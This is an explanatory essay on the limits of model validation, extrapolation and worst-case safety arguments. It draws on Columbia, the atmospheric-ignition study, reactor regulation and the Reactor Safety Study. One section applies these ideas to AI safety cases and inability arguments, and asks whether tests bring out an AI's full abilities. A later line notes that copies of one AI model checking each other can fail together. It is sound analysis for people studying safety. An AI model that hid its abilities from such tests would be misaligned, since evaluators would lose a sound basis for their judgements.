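The ± 0.97 is a 95 per cent prediction interval, which widens with distance from the tested pressures. To be cautious, they use its upper end and allow for 3.27 K of model error in either direction. They also allow for run-to-run variation, uncertainty about the flow along the tunnel wall and errors in solving the equations. With these allowances, the probability of the air falling below 80 K is between zero and 25 per cent, even though the predicted temperature of 85.3 K would on its own suggest that the tunnel is safe.

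This treatment is much sounder than assuming that a validated model has no error elsewhere, but it still assumes that the error continues along the same line. In the three experiments, the thin layer of air along the tunnel wall flowed smoothly. Nobody knows whether it would be smooth or turbulent at 20 megapascals. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this uncertainty in the tunnel's effective width, but they measured the trend in the model's error only in smooth flow. The method would fail completely for the transformer. The mismatch was zero in every test, so the fitted line would give zero error everywhere, with an interval of zero width, while the true error in service is 45 degrees.

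Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that some errors are hard to identify, for example when analysts make assumptions about damage or misuse, or have data on only parts of the system. Their method also does not apply when evaluators measure something other than the quantity that matters, such as counting solved hacking exercises to judge a risk of crime.

### When extrapolation is justified

Extrapolation isn't always obvious. Hills and Dowding (2005), in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, consider a model with 25 parameters. Testing every combination of a low, a middle and a high value would take 3²⁵ experiments, about 850 billion. (They print a far smaller number because of an arithmetic error.) Any practical set of tests leaves many combinations untested, like the bridge's heavy load in winter, often near the edges of the tested ranges. They also count it as extrapolation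 when engineers measure one quantity and use a model to infer another, such as the stress in a bolt from the stretching of the parts around it.

Engineers still have good reason to trust some models outside their tests. Hills and Dowding contrast models based on physical laws with curves fitted to data. Any trend in AI capabilities extended beyond the longest tasks tested is a fitted curve. A curve fitted to measurements of heat flow through one object is little help in predicting the flow through an object of another shape, but someone who has measured how well the material conducts heat can calculate both using the law of heat conduction. However, a model can have the form of a physical law and still have much of the weakness of a fitted curve. Darcy's law, for example, describes how water flows through porous ground. Hydrologists also apply it to soil that contains both air and water,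 using formulas they often chose because they fit measurements well.

In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) turn this contrast into conditions for justified extrapolation. They argue that agreement with test data isn't enough, because it shows only that the model works for the measured quantities under the test conditions. They consider models that combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable component models, such as a formula for how a material stretches. The theory can support a prediction for a whole system that nobody has tested, as long as engineers use each component model only within its tested range.

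This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the conditions that matter to a component differ from those that matter to the whole. A building may be larger than any that engineers have tested, but the formula for its steel depends on local stretching and temperature, which a laboratory can reproduce with a small sample. With the lorries on the small bridge, the steel would pass such a check, but the bond between the deck and girders would not.

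Oliver and colleagues also ask whether the prediction is sensitive to anything that hardly affected the tests. If a reaction rate has little effect on the test results but largely determines the prediction, good agreement in the tests is little evidence that the rate is right. They also attach the uncertainty to the doubtful component of the model, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan added it to the model's output. An error that engineers find by measuring one quantity then also widens the uncertainty in their prediction of a quantity they can't measure.

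Oliver and colleagues describe how an omission can pass two levels of testing. Suppose a component depends on some condition, such as temperature, and nobody has realised it. In simple laboratory tests the temperature stays constant, so the dependence doesn't show. In tests of larger assemblies the temperature varies, but the dependence still doesn't show if the measured quantities hardly depend on that component. Yet the final prediction may depend heavily on it. Engineers can guard against this by checking that, for each important component, the results of at least one realistic test depend strongly on that component. Oliver and colleagues concede that their method may give no warning of a process nobody has recognised, because there is no component to check.

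### The Crater equation and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the wing would survive re-entry. They estimated the foam's size and speed with remarkable accuracy, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). To estimate the damage, they used Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside.

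Engineers had developed the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. The predicted depth increases with the size, density and speed of the debris and decreases with the strength and density of the tile. The equation includes a constant taken from experiment, and its developers had checked it by firing small pieces of foam and dropping ice. The foam that hit Columbia was within the tested range in several respects but was far larger than the pieces tested.

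| | Range the equation was good for | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density in pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed in feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter in inches | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume in cubic inches | up to 3 | 1,200 |

Nobody had tested larger debris because engineers didn't believe it could hit the shuttle. Yet a 19-by-12-inch piece had come off the same part of the tank in 1983, and one about 26 by 10 inches in 1992. In 1999 engineers ran another series of foam tests, again with small pieces.

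In the small tests, Crater had always predicted deeper damage than the debris caused, so engineers called it "conservative". For Columbia, it predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted before and because its equation left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer part. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tile.

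The first reason holds only if Crater errs in the same direction for large debris as for small. Engineers had observed that direction only for small debris, so assuming it for large debris was as much an extrapolation as the predicted depth. With shape, density and speed held constant, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the debris's diameter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it predicts half an inch of depth per inch of diameter, while the true depth in inches is 0.2 times the square of the diameter in inches.

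| Diameter in inches | Predicted depth in inches | True depth in inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Every test up to 2 inches would show that this equation overstates the damage, but at 6 inches it would understate the damage by more than half. A careful reader of the tests might notice that the overprediction shrinks from 150 per cent to 25 per cent. Crater may not have behaved like this, but the engineers had no evidence that it didn't, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes Crater's precision outside the tested limits as unknown.

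The second reason was better, because the strong layer was real and could only reduce the damage. However, the engineers corrected for this one effect without knowing what else was missing. For instance, the tests had struck single tiles, but the shuttle's tiles sit in groups, and a large block could hit several at once. As with the nitrogen cylinder, correcting for one omission while leaving others in place can make an estimate worse.

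The front edge of the wing is made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The team assessed them with a similar formula, based on 1984 tests with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It indicated that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one scenario, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the team never fully explained its assumptions to the mission managers.

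The density argument leaves out size. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but the piece of foam had more than 500 times the volume of a test cylinder of ice. The foam therefore weighed about 1.7 pounds, over 20 times as much as the cylinder.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That summer, the board had foam blocks fired at real wing panels, at about the estimated size and speed. One shot cracked a panel, and another, in July, broke a hole roughly 16 inches across in a different panel. The investigators concluded that hot gas had entered the wing through a breach in the front edge. The accident therefore refuted the judgement about foam and ice, but it didn't show whether the engineers had been right about the tiles.

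## Conservative assumptions and worst-case bounds

Crater was considered conservative only because of its record in tests with small debris. In the stricter sense, a *conservative assumption* is a simplification that the evaluator has reason to expect will make the predicted danger too high. The reason may be that the omitted effect can only reduce the danger, like the bridge's kerbs. Or the evaluator may give the effect its worst possible value, or show that a law of physics limits its size.

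A household water heater, with invented numbers, shows how these reasons work together. The thermostat might stick, and an engineer wants to show that the water would still stay below 90 °C. The tank holds 100 kg of water, which takes 420 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and a timer cuts the power after three hours. The engineer ignores the heat that escapes through the tank's walls, because that loss only makes the water cooler. The starting temperature is unknown, so the engineer uses 30 °C, the warmest the mains water ever gets. The heating element is old and its output is uncertain, but by the conservation of energy it can't give the water more energy than it draws. The cable delivers at most 2.1 kilowatts, which is 22,680 kilojoules in three hours and warms the water by 54 degrees. The water therefore reaches at most 84 °C, 6 degrees below the limit.

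These assumptions can fail. The heater's walls let heat out only while the room is cooler than the water, so in a house fire they let heat in. A heater whose thermostat sticks has probably been running already, so the water may start at 60 °C, in which case it boils. Energy is always conserved, but the bound holds only if the engineer counts every source of energy. The designers of Castle Bravo knew the laws of physics but missed the energy from lithium-7.

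### The 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues on the American atomic bomb project that a bomb might set fire to the air. It could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released could heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe estimated the chance was very low, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb test was in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602.

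Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so they compared the two rates at each temperature instead of simulating an explosion. Because the processes were poorly known, they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and made the following assumptions about the gain.

- Every fusion releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for nuclear particles). This is the energy from the most favourable outcome, in which the nuclei rearrange into magnesium and a helium nucleus.
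- All of this energy stays where the fusion happened, although fast particles would in fact carry some of it away.
- Two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, even at low speed. In reality their electric charges push them apart, and slow nuclei seldom get close enough. The authors also did the calculation with this repulsion included.

The hot gas loses energy mainly through radiation. Its electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

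The "safety factor" is the energy lost divided by the energy gained, and the burning dies out as long as it is above 1. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. The original report called this fall "disquieting", as quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. With a factor of 1.6, the burning would spread if the true gain were 60 per cent above the exaggerated figure, or if the true loss were 37.5 per cent below the calculated one. The first error is unlikely because the pessimistic assumptions about fusion already make the gain too high, but they give no protection against the second, which is an error in the theory of radiation. According to Wiescher, wartime accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame had confirmed the estimated energy losses.

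"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also argues that no bomb then planned could heat enough air to such temperatures. Particles from fusion travel far before giving up their energy, so a small hot region would lose it. The paper estimates that the region would have to be a sphere about 57 metres in radius, and that heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material. In a region that large, X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. Leaving this loss out of the safety factor was safe because the loss can only help stop the reaction.

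Even so, they wrote that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was "highly desirable". They couldn't rule out that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They also pointed out that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through radioactive contamination. Their bound addressed whether the fire would spread without limit, which is a narrower question than whether the explosion would be safe.

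The margin also shrank as weapons grew. Hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first bomb, and underwater tests surrounded the explosion with water, which is much denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In the early 1950s the government had an accelerator built at Oak Ridge to measure the fusion of nitrogen directly. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In his other paper, Wiescher writes that the measurements confirmed Teller's estimates. The two accounts are compatible because he describes those estimates as most likely a reliable upper limit, and measurements can confirm an upper limit by coming out below it.

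Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory later worked out the general conditions for a spreading nuclear detonation. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* states in its abstract that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain one "under any circumstances". *Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024), a short student exercise in an undergraduate physics journal, puts the chance that the 1945 test would start a chain reaction at 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹. It adds little to the earlier work, and readers should ask how likely the calculation behind such a small probability is to be wrong.

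### Prescribed pessimism in reactor analysis

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water rushes out as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) gets too hot. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. The US regulation on these accidents, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

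The operator has to calculate this temperature, and since 1974 a companion text called Appendix K has prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculation, including these:

| Assumption | Why it raises the calculated temperature |
|---|---|
| Before the break, the reactor runs at 102 per cent of its licensed power | The fuel starts with more heat |
| Decay heat is 20 per cent above a draft standard of 1971 | The fuel keeps producing more heat |
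| The cladding never runs short of steam to react with | The reaction adds as much heat as it can |
| Where efficient boiling has stopped, it doesn't resume while the reactor empties | The escaping water removes less heat |
| The most damaging single failure disables part of the emergency equipment | Less water reaches the fuel |

The power and decay-heat factors multiply to 1.224 (1.02 × 1.2), so the calculated decay heat is about 22 per cent above the draft standard's value for the licensed power.

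Break size is harder to deal with, because the biggest break isn't always the worst. A smaller break can keep the reactor at high pressure for longer, and some emergency pumps can't push water in against that pressure. The regulation therefore requires calculations for a range of break sizes and locations. Assigning the worst value to a quantity works only if the evaluator knows which value is worst, and the worst value may lie in the middle of the range.

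In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began allowing operators to use a realistic "best estimate" model instead of the Appendix K calculations, if they also estimate the model's uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. Under the commission's guidance, 95 per cent is high enough. Years of experiments had shown that the Appendix K calculations considerably overstated the danger, and the resulting restrictions kept some reactors below the power they could safely produce. A calculation that combines several pessimistic assumptions may also describe an accident that couldn't happen, which is of little use to people preparing for a real one.

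A common method is to run the realistic model 59 times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range each time. If more than 5 per cent of all possible runs would exceed some temperature, the chance that 59 random runs all stay below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. So the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible runs are no hotter than the hottest of the 59. This claim covers only runs of the model, so it does not account for any effect the model omits.

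The change therefore has a drawback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method of Appendix K gives 1,150 °C for some reactor, while the hottest of 59 realistic runs reaches 980 °C. The calculated margin grows from 54 to 224 degrees, and the operator then raises the reactor's power until the hottest run reaches 1,150 °C and the margin is back to 54 degrees. Under the old method, the pessimistic assumptions had left an additional reserve of unknown size that might have covered an effect nobody had thought of, and the higher power has used up much of it. The best estimate still describes the accident better, but whether the old reserve was worth running at lower power depends on how much one worries about unlisted effects.

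An assumed containment pressure can be conservative for one result and not for another. The containment is the strong building around the reactor, and steam escaping from a broken pipe raises the pressure inside it. To show that the building won't burst, an engineer should assume a high pressure, for instance because some of the water sprays and fans that lower it have failed. But a high pressure helps to cool the fuel. As water rises around the hot fuel, it turns into steam, which has to escape through the broken pipe. At low pressure the same mass of steam takes up more room and escapes less easily, so it holds back the incoming water and the fuel stays hot for longer. Appendix K therefore requires the engineer to assume that all the pressure-reducing systems are working when calculating the cladding temperature.

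Assuming a high pressure is conservative in the building calculation, but using the same pressure to calculate the fuel temperature would underestimate it. Each result therefore needs its own calculation, even though the two sets of assumptions contradict each other and at least one must be false.

### The inability argument for AI systems

AI developers have borrowed the *safety case* from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest kind for an AI model is the *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. That paper sketches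 such a case only as an illustration and doesn't claim it would be sound.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version, which concerns hacking. It begins with "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically minded person with no hacking expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer looks for the risk models that need the least sophisticated abilities, then chooses test tasks to stand in for them. In the template, these tasks require the AI model to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. People with different levels of skill do the same tasks, to show what score would correspond to real help. If the AI model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that it can't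 enable harder attacks either.

Spelled out, the reasoning needs these premises:

1. Any seriously harmful attack requires at least the abilities that the easiest risk models require.
2. A system that fails the test tasks would also fail the real steps they stand for.
3. The evaluators brought out the best performance the system can give.
4. The system failed the test tasks.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is attractive because the developer never has to stage a real attack, just as Konopinski and his colleagues never had to burn any air. Goemans and colleagues restrict it to conventional attacks, because nobody can list the easiest version of an attack that has never happened. For new kinds of attack they rely on monitoring after release, and they concede that harm might come faster than the developer can respond. They also assume some steps without evidence,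 for example that they have identified every important way a test can fail to bring out a system's abilities.

The second premise is true if the test is at least as easy as the real task in every respect that matters. A test that is easier in one respect and harder in another doesn't give a bound. Suppose a hacking exercise requires the model to find a flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it, while real criminals can buy knowledge of a flaw. Skill can be scored on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

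| | Needed in the test | Needed by the criminals | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Writing code to exploit it | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The model fails the test because it can't find the flaw. It can still write the code the criminals need, even though that code is twice as hard to write as the code in the test. An evaluator who noticed only that the test used simple code would call the test easier than reality and its result conservative.

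The template avoids this mistake because it tests finding flaws and exploiting them in separate sets of tasks, each with its own limit. But most tests mix easy and hard features that evaluators cannot separate as neatly. An exercise is easier than a real attack if it has no human defenders, and harder if it has a small computing budget. A low score on an exercise with both features is therefore not a worst case in either direction. The word "easiest" raises a similar difficulty, because evaluators calibrate the tasks on people, and what is easiest for a person may not be easiest for an AI model.

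Later work has tried to strengthen the link between test and reality. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar the test tasks are to the dangerous ones, and requiring the test tasks to predict results on other tasks within a set range of similarity before anyone extends the findings further. Its example of strong predictive performance is an *R*² above 0.25. At 0.25, the predictions account for a quarter of the variation in the results, and the typical prediction error is still 87 per cent of what it would be if the evaluator ignored the test and always guessed the average (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). That may be good for research on human behaviour, but an upper bound needs much more accurate predictions.

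Another remedy is to leave a margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers choose a pass mark that should place the model some distance below the dangerous level. They measure this "safety buffer" in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. A buffer helps if the tests are slightly too hard or the next version is slightly better. Unlike the water heater's 6-degree margin, though, the buffer is measured in different units from the harm, and it assumes dangerous abilities grow at a rate the developer can foresee.

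An inability argument also stops holding once the system gains the missing ability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate phones, argues that an agent shouldn't be credited with safety merely because no harm occurred, since it may have failed to find the right button. The study therefore looks at moments when the next action decides whether the outcome is safe, and it found that general skill with phones doesn't reliably predict safe choices at those moments. A long record of harmless results from a less capable agent is poor evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

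### When the argument itself may be wrong

A bound can be so low that the main remaining danger is a mistake in the argument for it. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the only term that a safety report calculates. For the earlier example of a report that puts it at one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the same chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the formula gives:

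P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9 per cent of this total. Lowering the report's own figure to one in a trillion would hardly change it. More pessimistic inputs don't help much either, because they protect against wrong values but not against a missing mechanism or an algebra mistake. Ord and colleagues therefore hold that conservative estimates aren't enough for such risks.

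"Probing the Improbable" supports its 1 in 1,000 estimate with figures from elsewhere. One statistical estimate suggests that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. The paper also examines the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, where some people feared that collisions could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without harm. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

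The analysis was unsound because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would live on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the risk was still negligible as far as anyone can tell.

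That outcome points to the weakest number in the formula, P(*X* | not *A*). Changing it in the worked example from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from about one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. A critic can object that it's easy to invent a modest-looking probability for any disaster. The reasonable value is roughly what an informed person would have believed without the argument, and that belief also needs grounds. In 1942 physicists had some grounds for worrying about the atmosphere, since they knew that nuclei could fuse and hadn't measured how easily nitrogen does so. After the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, much of the reassurance no longer depended on the 1946 calculation.

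Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments make a safety case more reliable, even though each one could be flawed. They give the 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider as a good example. Its first argument is that any black hole produced there would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, in which case the charged black holes that cosmic rays make would already have revealed any danger. If that were wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

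If each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the chances are independent, all three are wrong once in a billion cases. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, they all fail together about once in 10,000 cases, and adding a fourth argument with the same assumption does almost nothing to reduce that risk.

The reasoning also applies to their own paper, as they point out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the one in a billion at face value. The weighted average of the two answers is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

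Courts could face the same problem if someone asked them to stop an experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A judge can't check the physics, but can ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. No human argument is reliable to anything like one part in 10⁴⁰, or even to the students' figure of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹.

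The correction hardly matters for moderate risks. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point against "Pascal's mugging", a version of the earlier objection that heeding tiny probabilities would rule out every action. It argues that the probabilities people claim for AI risks are very far from tiny.

Inability arguments for AI models don't come with a risk figure like one in a billion. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk limits because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably, and their template treats each supported claim as simply true. They suggest that developers might attach probabilities to the claims instead. If a case rests on six independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. That leaves a 26 per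 cent chance that at least one claim is false, in which case the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer gives any limit on the harm.

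## Hazards left out of the count or treated as zero

A nuclear reactor can fail in thousands of ways, so a single worst-case bound can't cover a power station. Engineers instead estimate how often to expect each kind of accident and add up the results, a method known as *probabilistic risk assessment*. The total leaves out any accident missing from their list and any known hazard that nobody can quantify.

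### Adding up accidents

Each accident scenario starts with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and continues with the failure of the safeguards that should have contained it. Engineers trace these sequences with an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. To find how likely a safeguard is to fail, they use a *fault tree*, which works backwards from its failure to the faulty valves, switches and human mistakes that could produce it. If *f*ᵢ is the number of times per year that scenario *i* should occur, the total is

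*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

Suppose a team lists three scenarios in which a reactor core melts (the numbers are invented):

| Initial fault | How often it happens | Chance that cooling then fails | Core melts per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe breaks | once in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Small pipe breaks | once in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Outside power fails | once in 10 years | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |

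The team calculated a total of 31 melts per million years, but they didn't think of floods, which reach the plant once in 1,000 years and disable the cooling one time in ten. Floods would add 100 melts per million years, so the true total is 131, more than four times the calculated one.

An accident's frequency can't be negative, so leaving out a scenario can only lower the total, whereas effects left out of a bridge model could raise or lower its result. An omission inside a listed scenario can still make the total too high. For example, if operators would restart the cooling half the time, the three listed scenarios would produce 15.5 melts per million years. Whether the final figure is too high or too low depends on whether the missing scenarios would add more than the missing rescues would subtract.

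### Two pumps with a shared cause

Reactors have backup safeguards, and the calculated benefit of a backup depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the original. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a flooded pump room or a technician who sets both controls wrongly. (The tenth is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic.) Write *p* for the chance that one pump fails and *β* for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is

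*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the independent figure. Testing each pump separately gives no hint of this, because each still fails once in 1,000 demands. Buying a third pump exposed to the same cause hardly helps either, just as a further safety argument hardly helps if it shares a doubtful assumption with the others. The same reasoning applies to copies of one AI model that check each other's work.

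Engineers can ignore shared causes only if *β* is far below *p*. When *β* is one in 1,000, the shared term equals the independent one and doubles the total. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *β* is below one in 1,000, they would need to examine about 3,000 pump failures and find no shared cause. Pumps that fail once in 1,000 demands would take about three million demands to produce that many failures.

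### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, directed about 60 people for three years. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The team screened thousands of accident paths, then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. It estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, so its core-melt figure of one in 20,000 per reactor per year represented a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

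Rasmussen's team admitted that it couldn't prove the list complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would significantly change the total. Its best argument was that a large release requires the fuel to melt, and the team understood the physical conditions that melt fuel. Every serious accident must involve too much heat or too little cooling, so analysts know what to look for, but they still don't know how many ways the cooling can be lost.

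The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and called the study the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They couldn't say whether those probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the factor of 5 was too small. Both can be true because large errors of unknown direction widen the range without showing whether the central estimate should go up or down.

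Some of the data were very limited. For example, Rasmussen's team fitted a probability curve to a single observed failure time to estimate how long a valve would keep working in a fire. Lewis and colleagues also found the treatment of shared causes inadequate. For some joint failures, the study had used a "square-root bounding model", which takes the geometric mean of the probability if the failures are fully independent and the probability if they always coincide. For the two pumps, these are one in a million and one in 1,000, and the geometric mean is about one in 32,000. The result is the same whether the pumps are in the same room or in separate buildings, so the formula can't account for what they share.

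The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. Such events can disable several safeguards at once. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems, but the operators improvised a way to keep the reactors cool. Lewis and colleagues cite Browns Ferry as an example of human adaptability, and they say that failing to account for this adaptability was a major reason the study overestimated risk. The fire therefore illustrates both a hazard whose omission lowers the risk estimate and a human response whose omission raises it.

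Another flaw raised the risk estimate. The study sorted radioactive releases into categories by size, then "smoothed" the results by adding 10 per cent of the neighbouring categories' probabilities to each category. In rare categories, the added amount was much larger than the original figure. The reviewers called the procedure "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

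In 1978, they held that nobody can list every accident sequence, so analysts should try to show that the risk from the missing ones is small. They counted a sequence as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) sets a stricter standard, that a reliable analysis must describe all the ways to the outcome and be "in principle complete". By the 1978 reasoning, a list alone can't meet that standard.

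Analysts had found no new significant accident sequence in the three years since the study. Some reviewers still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others thought unknown sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could support so much confidence for a system as complex as a reactor. Operating experience couldn't settle the matter. The study counted about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only melt rates above about one per 67 reactor-years.

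Six months after the review, in March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident began with an interruption in the water supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The study had ranked such disturbances, small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the commission's research nor its regulation adequately reflected this ranking. The study had therefore included parts of the accident scenario, but it had left out the poor instruments that misled the operators.

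The industry-side reviewers who thought the study's results were most likely too high also found its uncertainty range too narrow, by a factor of 13 according to Science Applications, Inc. Reviewers who disagreed about whether the results were too high or too low therefore agreed that the study had claimed too much precision. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commission as responding that it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable.

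### One reactor at a time

Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. The team adjusted somewhat for differences in local weather and population, but Lewis and colleagues objected that it hadn't estimated the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic switch for its circulation pumps. In accidents where the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction, this switch cut the calculated chance of a meltdown tenfold. Many other reactors had no such switch in 1975.

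The study multiplied the figure for one reactor, one in 20,000 a year, by 100 to get a national figure of one core melt in 200 years. If the figure for each reactor is right, this is the correct average number of melts, even if reactors tend to fail together. But the average doesn't show whether they will, which matters a great deal to people living near a site with several reactors.

If a site has three operating reactors, each with a one in 20,000 chance of melting per year, and they fail independently, all three would melt in the same year about once in eight trillion years. If a tenth of each reactor's risk instead comes from events that destroy all three, all three would melt together about once in 200,000 years. The figures for the individual reactors are the same in both cases, as with the pumps.

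In March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators and much of its electrical equipment. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three cores melted. Accidents at some reactors made conditions at others worse. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to save other reactors. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ventilation pipes and blew up the building of reactor 4, although that reactor contained no fuel at the time. An analyst who studied reactor 4 alone would have had no reason to include that explosion.

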